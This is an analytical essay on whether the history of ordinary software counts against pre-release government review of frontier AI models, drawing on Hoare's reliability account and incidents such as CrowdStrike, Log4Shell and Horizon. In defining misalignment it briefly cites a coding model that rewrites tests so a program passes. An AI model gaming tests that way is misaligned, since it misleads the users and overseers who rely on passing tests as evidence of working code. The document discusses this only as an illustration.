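# Frontier AI models and ordinary software: does the comparison count against review before release?

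## The argument from ordinary software, stated so that it can be tested

In a pre-deployment review, someone other than the developer examines an AI model before release. Governments already review some products this way. In the United States, for example, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Software companies, however, have mostly tested their programs as much as they saw fit, sold them, and fixed them when something went wrong.

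In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering allowing the release of advanced AI models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* quotes the remark in order to attack it. But the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 ruled out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of models, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). One of the oldest arguments against requiring approval is that software never needed permission and turned out well enough without it.

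Ordinary software follows readable instructions written by people or by tools under their direction. A payroll program multiplies hours by an hourly rate because a programmer typed that multiplication, and anyone who doubts the result can check that line of code. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was in July 2026.

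Developers train a frontier model instead of writing out its behaviour by hand. A computer works through a very large number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its outputs fit the examples better. To build a translator this way, developers collect sentences with their translations and write no rules of grammar. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that machine learning means programmers don't have to devise the logic for each new task. The final numbers are the model's weights, and people can copy them like any other file. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and planned to publish the weights eleven days later so that companies and governments could run and customise the model themselves, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against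 AI regulation* (2026).

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a trained model's behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters so that the model writes in the hospital's style. Release means making a model or program available to users outside the organisation that built it, such as by opening a chatbot to the public. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developers did not intend. A small-scale example is a coding model that rewrites the tests when a user tells it to make a program pass them.

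### The premises

The argument from ordinary software runs as follows.

1. Most software reaches the public without government approval.
2. That software is reliable enough.
3. It became so through testing, competition, liability and repair after release.
4. Frontier models are like ordinary software in the respects that made this work.
5. So approval before release is unnecessary.

This argument is a reconstruction. None of the advocates below asserts all of it in this form, and most focus on the first premise and say little about the second.

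### Who argues from software

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes the argument most fully in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023). He defends "permissionless innovation", the idea that the law should treat new products as "innocent until proven guilty". Its opposite is the precautionary principle, under which an inventor must show that a product is safe before releasing it.

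Thierer argues from history. Telephone companies and broadcasters developed under licences, price controls and equipment rules, which Thierer blames for keeping DuMont, a would-be national television network, out of the market in the 1950s. Computing was "born free", in that Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no licence to launch a new computer or program, and in 1997 the Clinton administration extended the same freedom to internet commerce. Thierer would rely on remedies that apply after a product does harm, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

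The figures in Thierer's study measure growth. The American digital economy's gross output of $3.70 trillion in 2021 is good evidence that computing flourished without needing permission, but it is little evidence of how well the programs worked. Thierer concedes that people are still trying to solve privacy and security problems the internet brought, but argues that regulators could not have solved them all in advance without stunting the technology.

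The technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has since made the comparison more explicit. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, its head of AI policy, Perault (2025), writes that "No single law regulates how computers are built", while anyone who commits a crime with a computer is held responsible. Congress also chose not to regulate the protocols that carry web pages and email. Perault wants the same division for AI, with laws that govern what people do with a model but not how it is developed.

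Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". A marginal risk is a new class of risk that arrives with a new technology and that existing policy cannot handle. Internet worms, programs that spread from computer to computer unaided, were one when they first appeared. In *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, an a16z podcast episode from January 2026, Casado said of today's models that "these are just computer systems". Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, offered malicious software as a precedent. Ramaswamy said that American law punishes people who send such code to break into other people's computers, but does not punish writing it, because security testers need the same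 techniques.

Software industry veterans have also made the argument. Steven Sinofsky, who led products at Microsoft for decades, argues in a conversation published as *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) that governments are rushing to regulate a technology they do not yet understand. In August 2026 he added in *Hardcore Software*, a newsletter, that AI "changes the speed and scale of computer security" but not the nature of the problem. This comes close to asserting premise 4, though only for security. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, repeated Thierer's phrase in a July 2026 post reported by Axios, writing that "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet". Sacks was attacking the push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and wanted government to deal with risks "in a targeted way".

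Many opponents of review before release do not use the software argument. Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), argues from the FDA's record of delaying and rejecting drugs, so a rebuttal of the comparison with software would not answer his case.

### How much review the argument rules out

Review comes in degrees, and the conclusion that approval is unnecessary denies only the top of the scale.

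- Notification: the developer tells an authority that a model is coming and files some facts about it. Makers of the simplest medical devices do something similar when they register with the FDA, at a cost that the Cato Institute puts at $11,423 a year.
- Voluntary testing: outsiders examine the model because the developer lets them. In 2026 the US Commerce Department signed agreements of this kind with frontier developers, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation does the testing, according to Lawfare.
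- Required audit: the law obliges the developer to submit to an outside examination, but the developer may release the model whatever the auditor finds.
- Approval: the authority can stop the release. The riskiest medical devices need FDA approval, which takes extensive data from human trials. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a standing government power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

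The argument therefore has two versions. The strong version is that there should be no review before release, even if it is voluntary. The weaker version is only that no authority should have the power to block a release.

In print, advocates who argue from software make the weaker version of the argument. Thierer does not find testing before deployment, or even an independent ethics review in some cases, "inherently objectionable" as good practice, but he worries about such advice becoming regulation. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* calls pre-approval a reversal of the American approach to software, but supports voluntary testing and common standards. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a "normal technology" and favor resilience over drastic controls, but they accept regulation of high-consequence uses.

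Aaron Poynton's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026) comes nearest to the strong version, but doesn't mention how software fared. Poynton argues that a 90-day review could erase a real lead in the race with China. Poynton also predicts that once a voluntary process exists, lawyers will start asking whether it is risky to skip it and agencies will start favouring the models that went through it, until developers are expected to use it.

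There is some evidence for that prediction. The James Madison Institute recounts that China's registry of algorithms began as a light duty that applied after deployment and became a licensing regime when officials started withholding approval. In the United States, according to *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models after the voluntary order of June 2. The White House then invoked export controls to keep foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic shut them down because it saw no other way to comply. Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". Londoño also dislikes FDA-style approval, but concludes that Congress should set up a regime by statute, with clear criteria and limits on the regulators' power. A writer in Just Security draws the opposite lesson from the same weakness of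 voluntary schemes, arguing that review should be mandatory because such schemes cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". A scheme should therefore be placed on the scale by what happens to a developer who refuses, rather than by its label.

### What would defeat each premise

Premise 1, that most software ships without approval, would be false if a count showed that most of the software people use needed an authority's approval before release. Medical software is an exception, and Casado grants another for computers aboard aircraft, but neither comes close to making the premise false. They do raise the question of whether a frontier model is more like the payroll program or the autopilot. Casado answers that the rules should depend on where people deploy a computer. That works well for an autopilot but is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which its developer releases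 for thousands of settings at once.

Whether software is "reliable enough", as premise 2 claims, can be measured by the harm its failures have done. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko takes this approach in an essay that the security expert Bruce Schneier recommends in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* (Schneier, 2019). Odlyzko observes that security breaches keep rising, yet the world does well, none of the predicted "giant digital catastrophes" has arrived, and makeshift security ("chewing gum and baling wire") has held up. *The End of Cybersecurity* judges the same industry by the quality of its code and finds that the kinds of flaws that let the Morris worm cripple the early internet in 1988 are still everywhere nearly forty years later. Both accounts can be right. If so, the premise holds in a modest form, that software is often bad and people have coped. It would fail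 if the losses proved larger than the cost of preventing them, and it applies to models only if people could cope with their failures too.

Premise 3 makes a causal claim, so it would fail if the main cause were something other than testing, competition, liability and repair. The computer scientist Tony Hoare gave much of the credit to testing and well-managed engineering, which supports the premise. Microsoft's history supports it less clearly. Worms that exploited its insecure software cost over $250 billion, in 2025 dollars, between 1999 and 2004, according to estimates that a veteran of the response cites in Lawfare. Security improved after "companies and policymakers" pressed Microsoft into massive changes. No authority had to approve Windows, and repair after release worked, but only after very large losses and with some official pressure.

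The argument is also weak on liability because its advocates disagree about it. Thierer relies partly on lawsuits to deal with harm. According to Fortune (2024), Casado attacked SB 1047, a California bill on large models that the governor vetoed in 2024, because it made developers liable, and he feared this would be like policing software developers. An advocate can oppose a particular liability rule and still accept liability in general. But one who wants model developers to face less liability cannot also cite it as one of the things that will make models reliable.

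The argument depends most on premise 4, the claim that models are like ordinary software. Any two technologies differ in many ways, so a difference counts against this premise only if it disables one of the mechanisms in premise 3. For example, tests might fail to predict what a model does in use, or a repair might never reach copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 analogies for AI, including software, makes the point that an analogy cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose. The purpose here is to decide whether fixing problems after release is enough.

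Casado's rule about marginal risk offers a way around this premise. Casado accepts that a proven risk "that doesn't exist with today's computer systems" would reopen the question of regulating development, but says nobody has shown one. Casado also cites the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song for the view that marginal risk remains an open research question. But an open question is not evidence that models are like ordinary software. It supports leaving the rules alone only if we have already decided that the public, rather than the developers, should bear the risk while the research continues.

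Thierer's exception sets a still higher bar. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer accepts that the case for precaution is stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". If all of these conditions must hold, the exception excludes any catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate, and many worries about misalignment concern such catastrophes. Someone could therefore drop the comparison between models and ordinary software and still use Thierer's test to oppose requiring approval before release.

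Even if the argument fails, that does not establish a case for review. Carpenter (2024) examined approval regulation for frontier models, meaning a government licence that depends at least partly on a required minimum of experiments. Carpenter found several reasons to expect a poor fit if regulators apply it simplistically, including the difficulty of defining the product and deep uncertainty about the harms. Delay is another drawback. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that AI models often come and go in 10 to 15 months. And if the comparison with software fails because tests before release predict too little about what a model will do, a government reviewer who relies on the same tests is in no better position than the developer.

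## How ordinary software became reliable without government approval

The third premise of the argument credits testing, competition, liability and repair with making software reliable. The best-known account of what made it reliable comes from Tony Hoare, who spent his academic career on methods for proving mathematically that programs are correct. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) admits he had thought testing would work less and less well as programs grew. By the mid-1990s programs had grown enormously and hardly anyone was proving them correct, yet they mostly worked. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) surveyed what companies were doing and tried to explain why programs were so reliable.

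The earlier pessimism was reasonable. A fault is a defect in a program, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that occurs when something triggers it. On the crude estimates Hoare used, professional programmers delivered between one and ten faults per thousand lines of code. A program of a million lines would reach customers with 1,000 to 10,000 faults, and in principle any one could disrupt the whole system. Yet telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines while engineers made thousands of updates a year. Hoare also wrote that software errors explained only ten or so of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers.

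Hoare credits the death count to an analysis by "Mackenzie", but the sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives different figures in *Knowing Machines*. He counted about 1,100 (give or take 1,000) computer-related accidental deaths worldwide up to the end of 1992, and attributed 30 of them to software error. Most of the rest resulted from how people and computers interacted. Software error accounts for a small share of the deaths in both sets of figures. The true share may be larger, because a faulty program, unlike a broken part, leaves no physical trace in the wreckage. MacKenzie also had no figures for how much people used these systems, so we can't calculate the risk per hour of use from his count.

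### Review and testing before delivery

Hoare gives the most credit to management. Well-run companies reviewed a project at every stage, starting with the specification, which states what the program must do and can be used to check its behaviour. Designers had to explain to a group of colleagues why they believed the design was right. If the reviewers were not satisfied, the designer reworked the design and presented it again, and the delivery date slipped by the time this took.

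The companies in Hoare's account checked their own programs before release. This supports the view that software did not need a government authority to become reliable, but it does not support the idea that companies can release programs without checking them first.

Testing's contribution is harder to explain, because a large program has far more possible paths through its code than anyone could try. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out that tests can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Hoare's explanation comes from factory quality control. When a kettle fails inspection, a good factory looks for the cause on the production line and removes it. Testing a kettle therefore also tests the process that made it, and passing a severe test is evidence that the other kettles are sound too. In software, the process depends mostly on people. Tests "test the programmer,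 not the program", as Hoare later put it, because rigorous testing drives error-prone programmers out of the profession. Engineers can also show the failure count to a manager who wants to ship too early.

This works only if programmers cannot tailor the program to the tests. Hoare wanted teams to write the tests from the specification before anyone wrote the code, to write many more than they would have time to run, and to choose at random, at the last minute, which ones to run.

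Hoare mentions one kind of formal certification, the standard test suites for COBOL and ADA compilers (programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions). He thought the tests added little confidence in a compiler's overall reliability, but made it fairly certain that it had the features its maker claimed. Experience had shown that buyers could not assume even that.

Engineers rerun regression tests after every change to check that what worked before still works. Programmers on a large system sent their changes to a central site, which combined them, rebuilt the system overnight or at the weekend and ran all the regression tests. If the new version failed, everyone kept using the old one. These included tests that had caught earlier bugs, especially bugs that customers had found, because code confusing enough to cause a mistake once is likely to cause it again. Even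 so, such test suites reportedly exercised less than 30 per cent of the code.

### Why repair in use works

Customers then find faults that the tests missed, and programmers correct them one at a time. Hoare compares this to swatting mosquitoes instead of draining the swamp, a method that is useless against mosquitoes but works surprisingly well on programs. He explains that some bugs cause trouble at once, so people find and remove them, while the rest hardly ever cause trouble, so people can live with any number of them.

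Most bugs do little harm because people use even general-purpose programs in "highly stereotyped ways". A word processor allows an enormous number of combinations of settings, but most people write letters with the same few. When customers first run their usual work on a new system, they expose nearly all the faults they will ever encounter. New reports then fall to a low, almost constant rate. Customers who do run into a problem often find it quicker to work around it than to report it.

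Hoare gives figures for this stage. Engineers who analyse a typical new error often estimate that, even if nobody fixed it, it would not recur for 5,000 years. Suppose that customers find 100 such errors a year. If each error in the code has a 1 in 5,000 chance of appearing somewhere among the customers in a given year, the code contains about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 of them.

So half a million errors remain in a program that its users consider reliable. If customers find 100 errors a year and programmers fix them all, a thousand years of repairs will remove roughly 100,000, or a fifth of the total. Customers will then still find about 80 errors a year. This assumes that no repair introduces a new error. Hoare concludes that after a certain point both customer and supplier do better to leave such errors alone.

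As Hoare says, this extrapolation is crude. At ten errors per thousand lines, a program would need 50 million lines to contain half a million errors, so the result is at the top end of what his other estimate allows. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact number, only on there being very many faults that almost never cause trouble, and there is independent evidence for that.

In 1984 Edward Adams published a study of how often individual faults in IBM's large system software caused problems. More than 60 per cent of the faults were so rare that a machine would have to run for thousands of years to meet any given one, and engineers came to speak of "5,000-year" bugs. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) summarises the result as a small proportion of the faults causing most of the failures. Adams modelled faults as having a range of rates, where Hoare had described two kinds, but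 on either view most of the benefit of repair comes from removing a few frequent faults early in the life of the code. IBM seems to have worked this way, since Adams reported that it fixed a bug the eighth time customers reported it.

Fenton and Neil also report that, in two releases of a major commercial system, almost all the faults testers found before release were in modules that then showed almost no faults in operation. Those modules may have received the most testing, but the study had no data on testing effort to confirm this. A count of known faults is therefore a poor guide to how often a program will fail.

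A rule also connects reliability to the amount of testing. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson traces it to Adams's work on IBM. A large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing if it is to run for 100,000 hours on average between failures. Under this rule, the chance that the next test produces a failure is roughly K/t, where t is the amount of testing and repair so far and K depends on the initial quality of the code. Engineers therefore have to double the total amount of testing to halve the failure rate.

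A company cannot keep doubling its own testing for long, but its users can do so unknowingly as they use the product. A few dozen paid testers might work on a product for a year before tens of thousands of outside volunteers, called beta testers, start using it. Anderson calculates that the volunteers' work soon far exceeds the paid testers', even if each bug is a hundred times harder for them to find because they cannot see the code. Vivek Haldar, in *How did software get so reliable?*, makes a similar point about operating systems and networking, which people have used for two decades or more.

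Releasing software gave it more hours of testing than any reviewer could have, and that testing covered the parts that mattered to users. This is the best support that the history of software offers to people who prefer repair after release to approval before it.

Hoare gives much less support to the other two causes in the premise, competition and liability. He says that error rates in every industry fall dramatically once the cost of errors moves "from the customer to the perpetrator". But in 2009 he cited a US Commerce Department report that put the cost of programming errors at tens of billions of dollars a year, most of it falling on users. He also thought a software maker in court could always defend itself by showing that it had followed the usual practice of the time.

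### Containing the failures that remain

Programmers also limit the damage from the remaining faults. Hoare compares this to a civil engineer who works out the heaviest load on a beam and then makes the beam at least twice as strong as it needs to be. In defensive programming, each team assumes that other parts of the system may malfunction. A program that sends a message stops waiting for a reply after a set time, and a program that receives a message ignores it if it is implausible. Programmers also write code for cases they believe can never arise, which may partly explain why normal testing and operation run less than a fifth of a large system's code.

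Some systems also run programs that check the central records for suspicious entries and reset them to safe values. These checks increased the average time between system crashes from hours to months in one type of system, but they sometimes lose data. Nobody notices this in a telephone exchange, but Hoare warns against using the method to direct aircraft, where losing data could make planes crash.

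The last defence is a fast restart, which returns the whole system to a valid state from the recent past. A restart doesn't remove the fault, but it often keeps the program from immediately failing again because it clears the conditions that triggered the failure. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* explains that many failures depend on temporary conditions, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing.

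People also help contain software failures, and Hoare says almost nothing about them. *How did software get so reliable without proof?*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, points out that his paper uses the word "operator" only once, in the phrase "operator error". It argues that whole systems became reliable, including both the software and the staff who keep them running. This criticism is fair, and it also means that a program's record under close human watch is weak evidence of how it would perform alone.

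### What the explanation depends on

Hoare does not list the conditions under which repair in use produces reliability, but his explanation needs at least five.

1. Use is repetitive. Past runs predict future runs only if users keep to the same paths. Hoare notes that the error rate "shoots up again" when a new version arrives. It can also rise when people use an old version in a new way. The Patriot missile battery that failed in 1991, with 28 deaths, had been running for over 100 hours, which officials had presumed no crew would do.
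2. Failures are visible. Someone has to notice that a result is wrong and trace it to the program. A crash is easy to notice, but a plausible wrong number can survive for years. At one English hospital, staff and software both applied the same correction to radiotherapy doses from 1982 to 1991, and about 1,000 patients received too little radiation before anyone found out.
3. Each failure does limited harm. Under this method a customer has to suffer a failure before the supplier learns of the fault, and IBM's customers had to report it eight times. That is acceptable for a misprinted invoice. It is unacceptable if the first failure is a disaster, however rare, and a fault that one machine would meet once in 5,000 years will turn up about once a year among 5,000 machines.
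4. Repairs stay local. A patch is a change made after release to remove a fault or block a failure, and it helps only if it leaves the rest of the program working. Adams found that some of IBM's fixes introduced new errors. In principle, Hoare says, whether one line of code is correct depends on every other line in the system. In practice programmers divide a program into parts with narrow connections between them, and regression tests catch much of what still goes wrong.
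5. There is a safe state to restart from. A telephone exchange can drop a few calls and start again. An aircraft's flight controls cannot stop for long in mid-air, and no restart will recall a payment that has already gone out.

A payroll program meets all five conditions fairly well. An autopilot fails the third and probably the fifth, which helps explain why aviation authorities certify flight software before anyone flies with it. A program that meets the conditions can stop meeting them when it gets new users, a major new version or control over something more dangerous.

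### Attackers

Everything so far applies to faults that people find by accident. Attackers look for faults on purpose, so a fault's rarity no longer protects anyone. By 2009 Hoare accepted that hackers exploit weaknesses that "no reasonable test strategy could ever remove", sometimes by triggering code that never runs in normal use. Defensive programming produces a lot of such code. He put the cost of the occasional worldwide shutdowns caused by attacks at an estimated $4 billion each.

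In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson shows how heavily the odds favour the attacker. Suppose a large product has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Together the bugs would cause one failure every thousand hours. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug in the first year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, or one per cent of the total. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, but his own inputs give the lower figures.) The chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is therefore about one per cent, so the attacker will probably get in even though the defender has tested for 10,000 times as long.

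Anderson considers three ways the defender's position might improve. First, if only one bug in a hundred matters for security, the attacker needs a hundred times the effort, but could get it by recruiting volunteers or trading bugs with others. Second, one repair sometimes removes a whole class of bugs, as a new compiler might do for a common type of memory error. The third and most thorough remedy is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that defenders can find every bug in it. Anderson did not expect this soon, because it would make work harder for the outside developers whom the big software vendors wanted to attract. In Anderson's model, anything that makes bugs easier for everyone to find, such as better tools, helps attackers and defenders equally.

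The computer scientist John Regehr (2012) reread Hoare's paper 16 years later and found that most of it had held up. Critical systems had grown, in some cases at least a hundredfold, and most people could still use a computer all day without major trouble, though Regehr had no idea whether software was better or worse than in 1996. He would have listed modularity, which means dividing software into separate parts so that each can be repaired locally, first among the reasons for software's reliability, and he was surprised that Hoare had said so little about it.

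Regehr called security the "Achilles' Heel" of software. He said the industry was stuck with a "deploy-and-patch model" and the accompanying market in ways to break into systems. The only better way he knew of was to prove security properties mathematically, which in 2012 was still extremely difficult for real systems. One reader objected that testing removes all the bugs that matter. Regehr replied that it removes many of them, but that his two home computers, one running Windows 7 and the other Ubuntu, were each downloading many megabytes of security patches a month.

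## How reliable and how lightly regulated ordinary software is in fact

Most people use software all day for years without suffering serious harm from a fault in it. Any fair test of the second premise, that ordinary software is reliable enough, has to start from that fact. The test should divide the harm by the amount of use, but nobody collects good figures for either. In its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, found no authoritative source on how often attackers had exploited the very serious flaw in Log4j. Robert Silvers, who chaired the panel, told CBS News that one reason was that no federal reporting requirement was then in effect across critical infrastructure.

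Well-documented failures can't tell us how common failure is. They can tell us how bad it gets, and how well repair works afterwards.

### Three failures and their repair

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors companies' computers for signs of intrusion. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a new file of detection rules that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and television stations.

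CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between the definition of one type of rule, which listed 21 fields, and the program, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for five months because every rule of that type, including those in the company's tests, had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules required a specific value in that field. The program therefore read memory past the end of the list of 20 values, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because it was built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values.

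CrowdStrike sent out a corrected file 78 minutes after the bad one, but computers that crashed every time they started could not download it. Staff had to restart these in a restricted mode and delete the bad file by hand. By July 29, ten days after the crash, about 99 per cent of the company's Windows installations were online again, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation.

This failure is a problem for both sides of the argument about review. CrowdStrike puts every new version of its program through Microsoft's certification programme for software of this kind. But those tests use the rule files that exist at the time, and this file came later, so the outside check before release missed the problem. Learning from use didn't prevent the failure either, because CrowdStrike did not release the file in stages, which could have exposed the fault while only a small group of users had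 it. The company has since introduced staged releases and lets customers choose when to take an update.

Log4Shell, the flaw that the Cyber Safety Review Board studied, was easier to fix in Log4j than to remove from all the software that included it. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record events, such as login attempts. Volunteers maintain it, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In 2013 the volunteers accepted a contributed feature that let text in a log message trigger a request to another computer. An attacker who could get the right text into the log, for example by typing it into a login form, could make the server fetch and run the attacker's code.

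An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on November 24, 2021, eight years after the feature went in. The volunteers published a fix on December 10, a day after the flaw became public. Researchers then found more flaws, and the volunteers had to release three more versions by December 28. Installing the fixes took far longer. There was no list of the systems that contained Log4j, and many organisations did not know that they had it, because it had arrived inside something else. No single number therefore gives the share of systems that stayed unpatched, and the available figures count different things:

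- Libraries, meaning packages that other programs build on. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem*, found that the affected proportion fell quickly to 65 per cent in three months but took 308 days to halve. After 15 months, 392 of the 9,220 projects they checked on the code-sharing site GitHub still used a vulnerable version.
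- Packages that did update. In Tanaka, Yamasaki and colleagues' *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (2025), 73 per cent of these had switched to a safe version within three months and 95 per cent within a year. This sounds better than it is, because the study recorded only 2,210 updates among 10,650 packages. Some of the others may never have needed one.
- Servers. About 125,000 were still potentially vulnerable in December 2023, according to a press report cited in *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026).
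- Applications in use. In late 2024 the security company Contrast Security found vulnerable versions in 12 per cent of Java applications, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*
- New downloads. Developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025, and about 13 per cent of those downloads contained the flaw, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*.

Contrast and Sonatype both sell tools for finding such flaws, and downloaded software may not be running anywhere. Still, all five figures suggest that most of the repair happened in the first year and that some copies have stayed vulnerable for at least four. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain for "perhaps a decade or longer".

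The damage was still smaller than experts had feared, though one US government department spent 33,000 hours, or roughly 16 years of one person's work, protecting its own networks. Attackers used the flaw, some to plant ransomware, but by July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that relied on it. The limited damage fits Odlyzko's view that people cope with bad security, although the Board's evidence on exploitation came mostly from voluntary reports.

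Of the three, Horizon did the most harm to individuals, and it did so without crashing. Fujitsu supplied this accounting system to the Post Office, the state-owned company that runs Britain's post offices. Faults in the system made some branch accounts show losses that had not occurred. The Post Office pursued branch managers for such losses from about 2000 to 2013, leading to about 1,000 convictions, according to Southern Riverina News' *Suffering of UK Post Office scandal laid bare in report*. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* instead reports about 1,000 prosecutions, of which 50 to 60 did not end in a conviction. At least 13 people are thought to have taken their own lives, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*, and the BBC reports that ten more attempted suicide.

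The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make such errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". It replaced that version in 2010, but Parliament did not pass a law clearing the people convicted until 2024.

The branch managers noticed the wrong figures at once. Repair in use also requires someone to trace such errors to the program, which the managers could not do because they could not inspect it. The organisations that could inspect it denied the problem. The law made this worse, because for most of the period English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. This presumption amounts to premise 2 as a rule of evidence, and it required the managers to disprove it when they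 were the people least able to do so. A count of crashes would have missed this, because Horizon could keep running and produce correct accounts for most branches while its errors ruined the managers of others.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations had failures within a week in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the causes they gave. Microsoft's email and office services failed on November 11, partly because of a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. Two days later, a malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments on November 16. On November 17, Apple blamed an internal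 update for an outage, and a classified network at the National Security Agency went down during maintenance.

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that an attacker had caused them, and the companies also reported no evidence of an attack. But organisations were hurrying to fix serious flaws that AI tools had recently helped to find in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and this rush may have contributed to some of the outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA.

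The evidence about the banks is weaker. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, repeats a Washington Sun report that Wall Street executives privately gave members of Congress the same explanation. Her own publication had not verified the report. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage and did not say what its summer fix was for. So the patching explanation comes from an official for one outage and from anonymous sources for others.

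The growth in patching is better documented. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, against about 170 a year earlier. Hoare's advice to leave rare faults alone doesn't work for flaws that attackers can now find easily. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is "not quite as good at creating patches" as it is at exploiting bugs. If so, suppliers will have to choose more often between leaving a known hole open and installing a repair they haven't tested properly. Ordinary software has therefore been reliable partly because its faults were hard to find, and it could become less reliable even if the code doesn't get worse.

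### Duties that apply without approval

No public authority had to approve Log4j or CrowdStrike's rule file before release, and the same is true of nearly all the software that people use. The first premise is correct. It is easy, though, to slide from "no approval" to "no regulation". Balayn and Gürses (2024), in *Misguided*, do something like this when they write that governments championed "digitalisation without regulation" until AI arrived. Their example is the postal websites that replaced counter staff, which policymakers largely ignored. But a postal website in Europe had to comply with data protection law all along. Even calendar software is subject to privacy and consumer law, as Ellul (2022) points out in *Should we regulate Artificial Intelligence or some uses of software?*

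Four kinds of duty apply to software that nobody has approved.

- Contract and negligence. A supplier has to deliver what it promised, and has to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property.
- Consumer protection. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including careless security. The credit agency Equifax failed to patch a known flaw in 2017, lost the personal data of 147 million people and agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle with the FTC and other authorities. In January 2022 the FTC cited that case when it warned companies to deal with Log4j.
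- Sector rules. Banks, hospitals and airlines must meet standards that extend to their software, and in a few sectors, such as aviation, an authority does have to approve it first.
- Breach reporting. All fifty US states require companies to tell people when certain personal data has leaked, and EU law generally gives a company 72 hours to tell the data protection authority.

These duties mostly apply to what someone does with software. Ellul defends this arrangement by arguing that governments regulate transport and aviation but not motors and engines, since otherwise the rules would cover the motor in an electric wristwatch. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because aviation authorities certify aircraft engines separately from the aircraft they go into, which shows that a regulator can single out a component when enough depends on it.

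In *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, the engineer Pete Warden asks why programmers escaped the licensing that civil engineers face. California began to license civil engineers after the St Francis Dam collapsed in 1928 and killed around 400 people. Warden thinks software has already killed many more, though he gives no count. He thinks programmers escaped licensing largely for practical reasons. Many are self-taught, and software has no location an inspector could visit, its design keeps changing, and it often has no clear owner. He concedes that it is "hard to argue with the success" of an industry that moved fast and broke things.

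Light regulation probably helped software spread. Having to get a licence for each new program would have been a heavy burden on the self-taught programmers and volunteers who wrote much of it, and Log4j is itself a free product that developers everywhere found useful. But there is no heavily licensed software industry to compare with, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from not requiring approval and how much from cheap computers and the internet.

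### Why American software suppliers seldom pay for failures

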